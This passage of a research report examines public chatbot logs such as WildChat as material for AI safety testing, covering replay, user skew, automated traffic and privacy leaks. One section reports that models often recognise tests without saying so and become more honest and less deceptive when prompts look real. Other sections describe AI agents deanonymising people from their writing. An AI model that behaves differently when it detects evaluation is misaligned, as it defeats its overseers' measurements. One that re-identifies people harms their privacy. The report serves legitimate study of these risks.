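| Reasoning considers oversight | 0.12% | Within 2.6-fold of the real rate | 0.84–76.0% |

The written tests were often recognizable as tests from their format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file with a particular name. When GPT-5.2 mistook real use for a test, the user was often trying out the chatbot informally or asking for help with schoolwork.

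The replayed conversations in this comparison came from ChatGPT, and GPT-5.2 had also written the earlier replies. WildChat is a harder case because its earlier replies come from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A new model might notice that the replies presented as its own are in another model's style. Neither OpenAI study reports how often models judged WildChat replays to be tests.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) found in *EvalDetectBench* that replacing recent replies doesn't remove every trace of the original model. They had six models replace up to nine of the last messages in real conversations, mostly about coding, and then judge whether the results looked like tests. The identity of the original model explained between 8% and 11% of the variation in the judgements, and this share didn't clearly decline as the models replaced more messages. The problem doesn't affect the roughly 59% of WildChat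 conversations that have a single turn, because no old reply remains once the new model has written its own.

Some indirect evidence suggests that models rate WildChat conversations as realistic. Ahlqvist and colleagues showed models a Petri audit and one of 20 original WildChat conversations, and asked which was more realistic. GPT-5.5 chose the ordinary audits only 1% of the time, Claude Opus 4.8 2%, Sonnet 4.6 10% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 14%. For the more realistic audits, the figures rose to between 6% and 26%, well short of the 50% expected if the two were indistinguishable.

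A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) compared WildChat messages, as examples of real use, with benchmark questions. In all six open models studied, the two could be told apart better than chance by measuring the model's internal activity. Yet when the models answered questions from an honesty test, at least 93.9% of each model's outputs contained no sign that the model had recognised the test.

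Models may be recognising little more than formatting when they identify tests. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 37 open models distinguished tests from real use. The best scored 0.714, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On a set of prompts in which benchmark-style formatting no longer indicated a test, the best score fell to 0.622, and several models that had done well fell to about chance. For replay, it hardly matters whether a model understands that it is being tested or only responds to exam-like formatting, because ordinary conversations usually contain neither that formatting nor other signs of a test.

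Needham and colleagues (2025) developed the direct question that Williams and colleagues used, and tested it on 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. Li and colleagues report that the transcripts included real chatbot conversations, but don't name WildChat or LMSYS-Chat-1M as sources. Their own examples of real use include 30 WildBench prompts, which come from WildChat, and some messages from ToxicChat.

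Removing the signs of a test can make models look better. *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* reports that when researchers rewrote test prompts to look more like real use, models became more honest, refused more often and deceived less. Nayan and colleagues found that models complied with harmful requests less often when told either that the situation was real or that a grader would assess them. A test that models recognise may therefore overstate or understate the danger, and researchers can't correct its results without knowing which.

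### Agreement with Petri

Sheahan and Carroll found that replay and synthetic audits rank models in almost the same order, which suggests that realism is not essential for comparing models. They collected replies from 15 models, made by four companies, to 10,000 WildChat prompts. GPT-5.4 Thinking judged whether each reply contained anything it considered misaligned, without a list of categories. They compared the results with scores from Petri, a synthetic audit, published in Leike's *Alignment is not solved* (2026). Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, describes automated auditing as very imperfect but the best available measure.

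Eleven models appeared in both sets, with a rank correlation of 0.973. Of the 55 pairs of models, 53 were in the same order in both, as would happen if one model moved two places and the rest kept their order.

Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations but don't know which is right. Ordinary conversations may reveal a general tendency to behave safely that also governs how a model acts when the stakes are high. If so, replaying WildChat could provide useful evidence about dangers that its users never raised. Alternatively, Petri's overall score may mostly reflect common faults, such as inventing facts or complying too readily, even though its scenarios target graver behaviour. Both methods would then be measuring the same everyday faults, and their agreement would be little evidence about serious risks.

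Release dates could also explain part of the agreement. Leike reports that models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all became more aligned during 2025. Two methods that both detect this improvement will rank newer models above older ones, even if their results suggest different reasons for it.

Another concern is that Sheahan and Carroll used an OpenAI model to grade both OpenAI's models and its competitors'. The judge was not told which model had written a reply, but it might favour replies that follow policies like its own. They compare this to "marking its own homework" and acknowledge that the Petri scores may be fairer to other companies. Using o3 as the judge reversed the order of only five of the 105 pairs among the 15 models. Since o3 is also an OpenAI model, this rules out a quirk of one judge but not a preference that both share.

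A comparison with only the parts of Petri that cover serious misbehaviour, such as deception or undermining oversight, would help separate the explanations. Until then, the result is a good reason to doubt that ranking models by overall behaviour requires real conversations. It doesn't weaken the case for using replay to estimate how often a model misbehaves, because a ranking doesn't include those rates.

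### Why rare, severe harms need written tests

Replay is least useful for very rare but catastrophic harms. Williams and colleagues give the example of a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. Replaying a million conversations would have less than a 10% chance of producing one case. For a 95% chance, researchers would need about 30 million conversations, almost 29 times as many as the first WildChat release contains. Replaying that whole release would give a 95% chance of detecting a failure only if it occurred at least once in about 350,000 replies.

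Such a rate can still matter. A service that handles a billion conversations would produce about 100 cases of a one-in-10-million failure.

Researchers can replay more of the conversations likely to cause trouble and then correct for the imbalance, an approach Williams and colleagues suggest for future work. Suppose 10% of a log is flagged, and a researcher replays 50,000 flagged and 50,000 unflagged conversations. The overall failure rate is then 10% of the flagged group's rate plus 90% of the unflagged group's rate. This estimate is more precise than one from a random sample of the same size if most failures come from flagged conversations. The method helps much less if the moderation classifier misses the dangerous conversations, as the older classifiers often did.

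No sampling method can recover situations that aren't in the log. A conversation from 2023 can't show what an agent would do with access to a company's email, or how a model would respond to an expert seeking help with a weapon if no such expert used the service. A researcher can write such a situation and run it thousands of times with small variations. This shows how the model behaves when the situation arises, but the researcher needs other evidence to estimate how often that will happen.

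## Who the users were and how that skews the data

How often harmful requests appear in a log depends partly on who was using the chatbot. The users in WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M were people who found a free website, accepted its terms and typed what they liked. Neither dataset is therefore a representative sample of the public, and both teams warned that their users were unusual.

Zheng and colleagues describe most visitors to the LMSYS site as hobbyists and researchers who wanted to try the latest models. People testing a model ask it different things from people who need help with a task, such as writing a letter to a landlord.

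Zhao and colleagues expect most WildChat users to have some connection to IT, because Hugging Face, which hosted the chatbots, mainly serves people who work with machine learning. Links to the chatbots also circulated on several Reddit forums, whose members may therefore be overrepresented. Anonymity probably attracted people who wanted to write things they would avoid on a site that requires registration. *AI Fiction in the Wild* adds that some users may have come because they couldn't afford ChatGPT or lived where it was banned. About a quarter of WildChat's users had IP addresses in Russia or China.

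We can't infer what users asked for just from knowing roughly who they were. Zhao and colleagues thought a technical audience might ask many coding questions. But when they classified a sample of 1,000 conversations, only 6.7% were about coding, while 61.9% were requests for help with writing, including creative writing.

### WildChat's users compared with Bing Copilot's

Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) measured how unusual WildChat's users are by comparing the extended collection, WildChat-4.8M, with 11,905 users of Bing Copilot. They sampled about 250 Copilot users for each number of active days, from one to 50 or more, to get enough heavy users to study. GPT-4o-mini labelled the purpose and subject of each conversation. The table shows some of the subjects for light users, who were active on 1 to 10 days, and heavy users, who were active on at least 26.

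| Subject | Copilot, light users | Copilot, heavy users | WildChat, light users | WildChat, heavy users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creative writing | 3.5% | 6.4% | 21.6% | 14.9% |
| Programming | 5.1% | 8.9% | 14.5% | 13.1% |
| Health and medicine | 6.5% | 8.0% | 4.7% | 5.8% |
| Computers and electronics | 9.5% | 5.6% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Home and car | 4.9% | 2.6% | 1.2% | 1.9% |
| Travel | 3.2% | 1.2% | 0.6% | 0.6% |

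WildChat as a whole most resembles Copilot's heavy users, though not closely. Hicke and Tomlinson measured this with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and grows the more they differ. For subjects, the divergence between WildChat and Copilot was 0.28 for light users and 0.19 for heavy users. For purposes, such as looking up a fact or generating text, it was 0.34 for light users and 0.26 for heavy users.

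Karnam and colleagues found that nearly 95% of the IP addresses in WildChat-4.8M had only one conversation. Many of these visitors may have been experienced chatbot users who did most of their chatting elsewhere.

The Copilot data is skewed too, because Copilot is attached to a search engine. Simple factual lookups made up 62% of its conversations at the start of the study period and 49% at the end, so some of the gap reflects what people want from Bing. The data also comes only from the English-language interface.

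The comparison is also of little use for studying misuse. Hicke and Tomlinson removed 677,000 conversations by filtering addresses and kept 2,522,330, which together almost exactly match the size of the non-toxic version. If they started from that version, the flagged conversations were already missing, and we can't tell from the study whether WildChat's users sent more harmful requests than Copilot's.

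### Why an address is a poor stand-in for a person

People can use several IP addresses or share one, for example through a VPN (a service that routes traffic through its own addresses). Hicke and Tomlinson, who could track Copilot users by logins and cookies, are cautious about their user-level results for WildChat. They found much smaller differences between heavy and light users in WildChat than in Copilot, and they suspect this is partly because some WildChat users were misidentified.

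*AI Fiction in the Wild* tried to correct for this among people who asked for stories. It assigned two addresses to one user if they were in the same state and had sent very similar prompts of more than 30 characters. This reduced 12,947 addresses to 10,082 estimated users. The method can also merge different people who pasted the same popular prompt, so the estimate isn't necessarily closer to the true number of users.

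The country field has the same weakness, since software infers it from the IP address. In *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia*, Persian accounts for 11.3% of the supposedly Australian conversations and Yoruba for 3.1%. Both figures are far above the languages' share of Australia's population, so VPNs or a few very active users are a more likely explanation than the paper's, which is that Australia is multilingual.

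### Automated traffic

Some of the users were programs. Hicke and Tomlinson call a conversation templated if it is one of at least 100 that begin with the same 500 characters. Templated conversations make up 39% of the non-toxic version of WildChat-4.8M, and the ten most common templates account for more than 15%.

The largest template, with 200,698 copies, comes from the automated agent in a group chat for the online game Blockman Go. The messages after the opening instructions seem to come from different players, so people may have written much of the text even though a program submitted it. Potts and Sudhof sampled about 1,000 English conversations from each month and found 1,654 of these transcripts, all from April to July 2025. The transcripts make up roughly 41% of the sample for those four months.

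Other templates show people using the chatbot to do bulk jobs for free. One generated synthetic data (44,020 copies), another produced descriptions of films in Russian (33,691), and a third checked whether texts were job advertisements (24,949).

The second-largest template, with 145,547 copies, is a request for the chatbot to write prompts for the image generator Midjourney. Potts and Sudhof trace it to a prompting strategy that went viral in 2023, so many of the copies may come from people who pasted it in themselves rather than from bulk jobs. It had practically disappeared by October 2024, whereas the other nine of the ten largest templates appear in bursts after August 2024. Stopping at the end of August 2024, as Hicke and Tomlinson did in their main analysis, therefore removes most of the bulk jobs but keeps the Midjourney requests.

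Templates like these can create trends that don't reflect changes in people. Potts and Sudhof had a model rate how skilfully each user worked with the chatbot. The share of moderately skilled users seemed to fall over time, but only because the Midjourney prompts had stopped. The Blockman transcripts then produced a sharp rise in the least skilled group. Potts and Sudhof excluded both clusters from most of their analysis, though they point out that a company running a chatbot should expect such traffic.

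The Australian study may contain a similar false trend. "Self-expression", which includes chitchat, games and role play, stayed mostly below 10% of conversations until late 2024, then reached 60% in June 2025. The study suggests that people increasingly used the chatbot for personal conversation. But June falls within the Blockman months, and the study doesn't describe removing templated prompts. The Blockman agent can't explain the whole rise, because the category had already reached 34% in January.

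Filtering by IP address won't reliably remove automated traffic. Hicke and Tomlinson found that the number of different addresses jumped along with the number of conversations, so some automated programs apparently used many addresses.

### Donated histories and OpenAI's usage figures

For their own dataset, InVivoGPT, Karnam and colleagues recruited 300 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and asked them to donate their existing ChatGPT histories. The participants obtained their conversations from OpenAI by using their right under European data protection law to a copy of the data a company holds about them. Most of them presumably did not know when they wrote the messages that a researcher would read them, whereas WildChat's users knew from the start, which may have changed what they wrote (the observer effect).

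Donors needed at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity to take part. Only 837 of the 2.6 million addresses in WildChat-4.8M met the same standard. Karnam and colleagues compared a random 300 of those 837 with the donors.

| | 300 WildChat addresses | 300 ChatGPT donors |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 125,495 | 138,231 |
| Turns | 327,597 | 825,672 |
| Turns per conversation | 2.6 | 6.0 |
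| Average length of a conversation | 0.4 hours | 16.6 hours |
| Average period of activity | 333 days | 714 days |

The 16.6 hours presumably include long breaks before people returned to an old conversation. Even among its most active users, WildChat therefore underrepresents the long, resumed conversations in which a chatbot's behaviour might gradually change.

The donors aren't typical either. They came from five Western countries, 61% were men, and all were willing to share their histories for a few dollars. People with embarrassing or incriminating chats had good reason to decline. Other researchers also can't use the data in place of WildChat, because Karnam and colleagues promised to delete it within three years of finishing the research and not to share it.

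OpenAI's usage figures cover far more people than the public chatbot logs do. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* sorted WildChat-4.8M's Australian conversations into the categories OpenAI uses for its global statistics.

| | WildChat, Australia | OpenAI, worldwide |
|---|---|---|
| Related to work | 61.1% | 37.3% |
| User wants a task done | 74.8% | 39.8% |
| User wants information or advice | 13.9% | 42.1% |
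| Practical guidance | 14.7% | 28.8% |
| Self-expression | 16.7% | 7.5% |

Much of the gap between the study's work-related share for Australia and OpenAI's worldwide figure probably comes from WildChat itself, because the study's samples from four other countries also exceed OpenAI's figure. The study concludes instead that Australians may use ChatGPT in a distinctive way. The work-related share of WildChat conversations was 40.9% for the United Kingdom, 51.0% for the United States, 53.0% for Canada and 83.8% for China. The periods covered also differ, and the study relied on a model's labels for these categories without checking them by hand.

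### How the skew reaches safety data

A few people who write a lot of fiction can shape a dataset's safety statistics. *AI Fiction in the Wild* reports that 34% of WildChat's English conversations involve fiction, but this falls to 7.1% when each estimated user contributes only one conversation. Two percent of the fiction users, or about 200 people, produced more than 80% of the fiction conversations, at least 156,000 in total and nearly 800 each. Since 71% of the flagged English conversations involve fiction, these 200 people probably have a large effect on WildChat's toxicity rate.

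*Trust No Bot* found the same pattern with different labels. Story writing was the most common task in a random sample of 1,000 conversations, but requests for explanations came first in a sample of 5,000 with only one conversation per address. The second sample also left out conversations that began with the same 20 characters as another. "Write a story about " is exactly 20 characters, so this rule alone could have removed many separate requests for stories.

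People testing the models skew the LMSYS logs. Zeng and colleagues examined 777,453 English conversations and found that adversarial and explicit requests were more common at the start of a conversation than later. The Moderation API flagged 4.03% of first user turns and 3.25% of later ones. Word patterns for jailbreaks and aggressive demands matched 1.14% of first turns and 0.53% of second turns, which would fit visitors arriving with a prepared prompt. Insults and threats rose from 0.84% of first turns to 1.25% of twelfth turns. ToxicChat contains only first messages, so it probably has more jailbreaks and fewer outbursts of frustration than a sample of whole conversations would.

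Each model also had a different audience. The API flagged a user message for harassment or hate in 0.54% of conversations with Claude 1 and in 7.21% of those with FastChat-T5-3B, a small open model. To see whether the models had provoked these messages, Zeng and colleagues looked at first turns, which users wrote before the model had replied. The first-turn rate was 36 times higher for the highest model than for the lowest, or 15 times higher after repeated openings were removed. On later turns, it was only 6.7 times higher. Most of the variation was therefore present before the models had replied. Some users may have picked a model with few restrictions, while others may have adapted their prompts to the model they were given, and there isn't enough information in the published records to separate the two.

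These differences in audience can even reverse a conclusion. Within conversations, users sent a hostile message after 3.16% of the chatbot's apologies and 1.66% of its other replies. Yet models that apologised more often received less hostility on average, which alone might suggest that apologies calm people down. Zeng and colleagues think this pattern arises because models with more safety training apologise more and also attract calmer users.

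Zeng and colleagues warn against treating any of their rates as typical of a deployed chatbot. Yan and colleagues collected ShareChat from commercial products. The Moderation API flagged 2.9% of its user turns, less than half of WildChat's 6.05%. The rate varied between products, from 1.3% for Perplexity, which people mostly use for search, to 4.0% for Grok.

Selective sharing gives ShareChat the opposite bias from WildChat. Yan and colleagues found the links through the Internet Archive, so ShareChat includes only shared conversations whose links the archive had saved. They don't treat either collection as ground truth. If anonymity makes WildChat's rate too high and selective sharing makes ShareChat's too low, the rate for ordinary ChatGPT use lies between them. This is only a rough guide, because the collections also differ in period, language and product.

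One person can account for most of the harmful conversations in a log. Suppose 90 people have 10 conversations each, and nine of them each make one harmful request. A 91st person has 100 conversations, 91 of them harmful. The log then contains 1,000 conversations, 100 of them harmful.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Harmful share of all conversations | 10% |
| Harmful share without the heavy user | 1% |
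| Expected harmful share with one random conversation per person | 2% |
| Share of people who made any harmful request | 11% |

All four figures are correct, but they measure different things. A company deciding how many moderators to hire needs the first, because the heavy user's requests are real traffic. A researcher who wants to know how many people attempt misuse needs the last. Sampling one conversation per person gives neither figure, since it usually misses someone who made a harmful request in only one of ten conversations.

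The usual margin of error is also too narrow here because it treats the 1,000 conversations as independent. It gives the 10% rate a 95% confidence interval of about 8% to 12%, yet without that one person the rate would have been 1%. A better method is to resample whole users many times, rather than single conversations, and see how much the rate changes. This is possible with WildChat, at least by IP address, but not with LMSYS-Chat-1M, whose records don't identify users.

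### What corrections can and can't repair

Taking one conversation per IP address limits the influence of heavy users, but IP addresses don't reliably identify users, and this method discards most of what active users wrote. It also gives someone who visited once the same weight as someone who visited daily, which makes sense for describing people but not traffic.

Removing duplicates doesn't require IP addresses, so it also works on LMSYS-Chat-1M, where 37.4% of the user turns that Zeng and colleagues' methods flagged were exact repeats of earlier ones. The result depends on what counts as a duplicate. Matching on the first 20 characters removes unrelated requests that start alike, while matching on the first 500 misses every shorter template. Either rule can also remove copied jailbreaks, which a study of attacks may need.

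Reweighting keeps all the conversations but changes how much each group counts. The researcher divides the log into groups, measures the harm rate in each, and averages the rates, weighting each by the group's share of real usage instead of its share of the log. For two groups with real shares w₁ and w₂ and harm rates r₁ and r₂, the corrected rate is w₁r₁ + w₂r₂.

Heavy users who request fiction may nearly double WildChat's rate of toxic flags. About 35% of English fiction conversations have a toxic flag, compared with 7% of the others. Fiction makes up 34% of the log, and the overall rate is 17%. If each user counted once, fiction's share would be 7.1% and the rate would be 0.071 × 35% + 0.929 × 7%, or about 9%. This assumes that people who ask for an occasional story trigger flags as often as heavy users do, which may well be wrong.

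Reweighting by a different trait can move the rate the other way. If 2% of work conversations and 6% of other conversations in the Australian data were harmful, the overall rate would be 3.6%. Reweighting to OpenAI's lower worldwide share of work conversations would raise it to 4.5%. A researcher therefore needs to choose traits that are closely related to the harm being measured. OpenAI's published categories describe ordinary topics and purposes, not how many users are determined to misuse the model.

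Large weights also make an estimate less reliable. If a group makes up 1% of the log but 10% of real usage, each of its conversations counts ten times, and a few odd ones can change the result.

None of these methods can represent people who never used the service, because a group with no conversations in the log can't be reweighted. Some people would ask ChatGPT about an illness or a crime but would never type the same question into a service that might publish it. An expert planning something dangerous would have even more reason to stay away. The methods also can't recover what WildChat's users would have written if they had thought their conversations were private.

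### Where skew matters most

Skew is the biggest problem when researchers want to know how common misuse is. Even with a perfect classifier, they could only measure how common it was among the people who used these websites.

The unusual audience is often an advantage for collecting varied attacks. Someone who rewords the same request 50 times counts once in an estimate of how many users attempt misuse, but may supply 50 useful examples for a test set. Keeping only one conversation per IP address could discard 49 of them. The skew still affects which attacks appear, so a log made up largely of requests for explicit stories won't contain many examples of fraud.

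Replay falls in between, since OpenAI's researchers found that WildChat gave useful predictions of a new model's behaviour despite its skew.

Skew also affects tests of moderation classifiers, even when it doesn't change which messages they catch. Suppose a classifier catches 70% of harmful messages and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. If 7% of messages are harmful, as in ToxicChat, 84% of its flags are correct. On a product where 1% of messages are harmful, only 41% of its flags are correct.

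## Personal data that remains in the logs

The hashed IP addresses and browser details that let researchers group WildChat's conversations by user also make those users easier to trace. The conversations can reveal even more, because people paste in emails and job applications and ask about their health. The WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M teams both tried to remove personal data before publishing, but later studies still found a lot of it in WildChat.

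Personal data left in the logs creates three risks. Someone browsing the logs may read a phone number or a secret. Someone may link conversations that one user held on different days, and learn more from them together than from any one alone. Someone may also work out the user's name. Linking and naming are both forms of re-identification, but a high success rate at one is weak evidence of success at the other.

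### How the two teams cleaned the text

Zhao and colleagues cleaned WildChat with Presidio, a Microsoft tool that finds and masks personal data. They combined it with named-entity recognition, which labels words as the names of people, places or organisations, and added their own rules. The software looked for data such as names, phone numbers, email addresses, credit card numbers and web addresses. WildChat contains at least 68 languages, and the paper lists ten that the cleaning covered: English, Chinese, Russian, French, Spanish, German, Portuguese, Italian, Japanese and Korean.

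Zheng and colleagues give much less detail about LMSYS-Chat-1M. They made their "best efforts" to remove personal data, but don't name a tool or give a count. In one place they say they removed the information, and in another that they removed whole conversations containing it. Otherwise they left the text as it was, and they kept unsafe conversations so that researchers could study them.

Rules of this kind detect personal data by its format, such as the @ sign and domain in an email address or the predictable number of digits in a credit card number. They may miss a phone number typed in odd groups or a name in lower case. *Trust No Bot* reports that Presidio often missed personal data in WildChat, especially when it was badly formatted.

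Some details identify a person but have no form that software can recognise. For example, a user might write, "My sister is the only midwife on the island and she has just been arrested." The software has nothing to mask because the sentence contains no name, number or address, but everyone on the island would know who she was.

### What a second detector found

*Trust No Bot* used a different detector, a commercial Microsoft Azure service, on 5,000 English conversations from the cleaned WildChat, one per IP address. It found some kind of personal data in more than 70% of the queries.

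That figure greatly overestimates how many people revealed something about themselves. Most of what the detector found was names of people and organisations, and many of the names probably belong to characters in stories. Software can't distinguish an invented cruel husband in a story from one based on the user's own husband, and often a human reader can't either. The detector also misclassified pieces of code as web addresses and, less often, as organisations.

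The researchers looked for such errors and dropped the categories with the most, including passport and national identity numbers. This removed false alarms but also at least one genuine passport number. They kept the category for international bank account numbers, although it contained none. Most of its entries were still private because they were access tokens, codes that let a program use someone's account with a service such as Telegram.

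The detector flagged 48% of translation requests and 16% of requests to edit code. Both rates are below the sample average, but they may be better evidence of real disclosure, because people tend to translate real letters and documents.

Some of the data was real. Email addresses, physical addresses and IP addresses were the rarest categories. When the researchers read these entries, they found that nearly all of the labels were correct and many of the addresses belonged to real people. Other conversations contained a work email about a negotiated price and a teacher's recommendation letter for a student. The study doesn't count how many conversations contained confirmed data about a real person.

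The researchers also had GPT-4 look for sensitive topics that personal-data detectors don't cover, such as sexual preferences and drug use. Almost 15% of the queries mentioned one. The list of topics also includes homework and fandom (enthusiasm for a particular book or show), so some of these queries wouldn't embarrass anyone. Healthcare came up in 4.1% of the sample, or about 200 conversations.

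The researchers checked the labels by reading 20 conversations that GPT-4 had assigned to each topic, and found an average accuracy of 87%. They didn't report a similar check for conversations that GPT-4 had missed. They also dropped one topic, quoted emails and messages, because its accuracy was below 70%. That topic would have been the most useful for finding out how often users shared other people's personal information.

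### People who never used the chatbot

Users who agreed to have their conversations published also wrote about people who had not agreed. In *Developing Story*, Brigham, Gao and colleagues (2024) found a clear case of this among journalists who used WildChat.

The researchers started from an early version of WildChat with 650,000 conversations and selected about 5,000 turns that contained at least four types of personal data. In these turns, they noticed people using the chatbot to write articles for two local news outlets. They then searched the whole collection for place names connected with the outlets and compared the chatbot's drafts with articles on the outlets' websites. They matched 148 turns in 78 conversations to 111 published articles.

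The journalists had pasted in 182 pieces of source material, including 16 interviews and five emails. Most of the interviews had nothing sensitive in them, but one was a complete WhatsApp conversation that contained a source's phone number and details about the source's children, including their health conditions. Nothing suggests the source knew the conversation would be pasted into a chatbot or end up in a public dataset.

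Two outlets are too few to show how common such exposure is. Brigham and colleagues found them because they were looking for conversations full of personal data, and they may have missed other journalists. But the same exposure can happen whenever someone asks a chatbot to summarise a meeting or answer a friend's message.

### Linking one author's conversations

WildChat's hashed IP addresses and browser details can be used to link some conversations, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge. LMSYS-Chat-1M has neither, so anyone trying to link its conversations has to rely on the text.

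Text can also connect WildChat conversations from different addresses. Deshmukh, Benedict and colleagues (2026), in *The Garden of Forking Prompts*, used it this way to study how people revise requests for stories. They compared the first 300 tokens of each prompt and linked any two prompts that shared at least half of their three-token sequences. Prompts from different addresses often fell into the same group, and the researchers treated those addresses as one user.

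When the method found an earlier version of a prompt, that version was in a different conversation 94.2% of the time. Two of the researchers checked 100 pairs of prompts and reached the same result as the software on every one, but they were checking whether the prompts were versions of the same text, which doesn't prove that one person wrote both. One supposed user had 5,560 separate families of edited prompts, so the method may sometimes have counted several people who had copied the same popular prompt as one user.

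In *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity from LLM Providers?*, Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026) tried to link conversations by the same user in the non-toxic version of WildChat-4.8M. Near-copies are easy to link, so they removed exact copies and most conversations that began or ended alike. This left 172,509 conversations from 25,357 users. They defined a user by the combination of hashed IP address and browser details.

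They then treated the newest quarter of the conversations as anonymous and tried to match them to users from the earlier ones. The simplest attack used an embedding model to find the earlier conversation with the most similar user messages for each anonymous conversation, and accepted the match if confidence in it was high enough.

Depending on the test, roughly 500 to 1,500 users in the newest quarter also appeared in the earlier data. The attacks correctly linked at least one conversation for up to about 10% of these returning users. At that setting, they also wrongly identified 10% of new users as returning. Random guessing with the same error rate for new users linked no more than 1% of returning users.

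The chance that a particular match is correct differs from the 10% and depends on how many users are new. Suppose there are 1,000 returning users and 1,000 new ones. The attack correctly links 100 returning users and wrongly accepts 100 new ones, so at most half of the users it accepts are correctly matched. With 5,000 new users, it would wrongly accept 500, and at most one in six would be correctly matched. The real shares would be lower because the attack also matches some returning users to the wrong person.

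The 10% figure counts every user for whom the attack made at least one correct link, so it does not mean that an attacker could recover 10% of users' full histories. The attack does not reveal anyone's name, and it is too unreliable to prove that two conversations have the same author, but it could give a determined investigator a short list to check by hand.

In other ways, the test may understate the risk. It counts someone whose address changed as a new user, so some matches scored as false may be correct. It also left out conversations with a toxic flag and repetitive prompts, which are the easiest to link. On SWE-Chat, the collection of real coding sessions, the attacks linked 50–75% of about 30 returning users. Those users averaged 27 conversations each, compared with seven in the WildChat data, and they probably wrote about the same projects repeatedly. The attacks may therefore link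 far more than 10% of heavy WildChat users.

Altering the messages did little to lower the share of users linked. Pham and colleagues tried one tool that changes writing style and another that masks identifying details and removes quirks such as emoji. They also tried adding misleading text to interfere with the embedding model. Changing a conversation's style doesn't change its subject, and a defence fails for a user if even one of their conversations remains linkable.

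### Naming the author

Zhao and colleagues wrote that their precautions made it "not feasible to trace any conversation back to an individual user". The journalism study is evidence against this. The median overlap between the chatbot's draft and the published article was 0.62, which roughly means that 62% of the draft's words reappeared in the same order. Most of the articles came out the same day or the next. Anyone who publishes what the chatbot wrote for them creates a similar link between the conversation and the published text, and at a small news outlet that link may identify one person.

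An attacker may also start with a person and look for that person's conversation. *A False Sense of Privacy* (Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2025) simulated this on WildChat by giving a search program three facts from a conversation, reworded so that it couldn't rely on matching exact phrases. The program found the right conversation 97% of the time in the original data and 82% of the time after Azure's tool had removed the personal data it detected. Having GPT-4o repeatedly guess and remove personal attributes, such as age and occupation, reduced the rate to 65%.

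The test assumes that the attacker knows three things the person told the chatbot. A spouse or colleague might know them, but a stranger rarely would. The test also assumes that the conversation is in the data, but a real attacker usually wouldn't know whether the person had ever used WildChat.

Alarming results from 2026 show that AI can often identify strangers from their writing, though the text tested did not come from chatbot logs. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) took 338 people's posts on the technology forum Hacker News, removed direct identifiers, and gave summaries of the posts to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent correctly named 226 of the people (67%) and gave a wrong name for 25, at a cost of $1 to $4 per person. All 338 had linked to their LinkedIn profiles on the forum, which let the researchers check the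 answers, but people who care that little about anonymity are probably easier to identify than most.

Others used interviews that Anthropic had redacted and published, in which professionals described how they use AI. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) took 24 interviews with scientists who mentioned published work and matched six to specific publications, spending less than 50 cents and about four minutes on each. Some of the publications had several authors, so a match didn't always identify the scientist. Lermen and colleagues later identified nine of 33 scientists from the same collection, but they had to judge the matches themselves because nobody has published the true names.

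Wen and Li (2026), in *AGENTDOXX*, examined all 1,250 interviews and verified 43 matches, or 3.4%. To test attacks where the correct identity was known, they then had a model write 822 artificial interviews based on public information about real people. The best systems named the right person in 47–48% of them.

They also tested Presidio, the tool used on WildChat, on 143 of the artificial interviews. It lowered the average identification rate across 12 model configurations only from 75% to 62%, and at least one configuration still named the right person in 85.3% of the interviews. The sample contained only interviews that at least one configuration had already solved, so the 85.3% doesn't apply to interviews in general. The researchers had removed people's names beforehand, which left Presidio little to mask. Even without a name, a job, a project and a few dates can be enough to identify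 someone.

Wen and Li's rates can't be applied to WildChat or LMSYS-Chat-1M, which they did not test. The people behind the artificial interviews had revealed their identities on Reddit and had web pages about themselves. Each interview also contained around 800 words from the interviewee, largely about work, while the median conversation in Pham and colleagues' WildChat data had 45 words from the user. Most single conversations in the logs probably contain too little to identify anyone, but a heavy user's conversations, if linked, could together contain far more than an interview.

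### Why a published copy cannot be recalled

The WildChat team removed the journalists' conversations from the public version after Brigham and colleagues reported them, and Deshmukh and colleagues note that the latest version omits some users who asked to be removed. But the team can't delete copies that people have already downloaded, or text that others have put into their own datasets. Someone with an old copy could also compare it with the new one to see which conversations the team removed.

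Meanwhile, the attacks are improving. In the sample of 143 interviews, GPT-4.1 Mini, released in April 2025, identified 42% of the people when it could search the web. GPT-5.6 Terra, released in July 2026, identified 95% at its highest reasoning setting. The models are of different classes, so a year's progress doesn't explain the whole gap, but an attacker can use the best model available. A company can clean its private logs again when a better attack appears, while a public log from 2023 keeps only the protection it had when it was released.

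New public information increases the risk that someone could identify a user. Li points out that a scientist who described an unfinished project may become identifiable when the paper comes out. A WildChat user who asked for help with a business plan could likewise become identifiable when the business opens.

Li told Anthropic about the matches within a day of the interviews' release and suggested taking the transcripts down. Anthropic kept them online, noting that participants had consented to the release of raw transcripts. It called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard", which is a fair description of masking names.

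Stronger protection has to come before publication, and it makes the data less useful. Xin and colleagues trained a small model, GPT-2, on WildChat and used it to generate artificial conversations that could be released instead. By their measure, an attacker could recover 17% of the original information, compared with 74% after Azure's cleaning. Adding differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one record can influence the result, reduced this to 12%. But the text became barely coherent, scoring under 2 out of 5, and the mix of tasks no longer matched the original well. A newer model might write better conversations, but any method that obscures individual records is likely to obscure the rare ones that safety researchers want.

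### Why safety mining raises the stakes

A search for harmful requests returns many of the conversations that users would least want others to read, such as sexual fantasies and messages about self-harm. Safety researchers then copy this material into smaller datasets, label it and pass it to annotators and other models. A confession is much easier to find among a few thousand conversations than among a million.

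People who write such messages may also be easier to link across conversations, because someone who returns to the same fantasy dozens of times leaves a long and distinctive record. Deshmukh and colleagues compared story requests by the same users and found that families of related prompts were 1.78 times as large when the prompts were explicit. Among these users, 42% of families with five to nine prompts contained explicit material, compared with 76% of families with at least 50.

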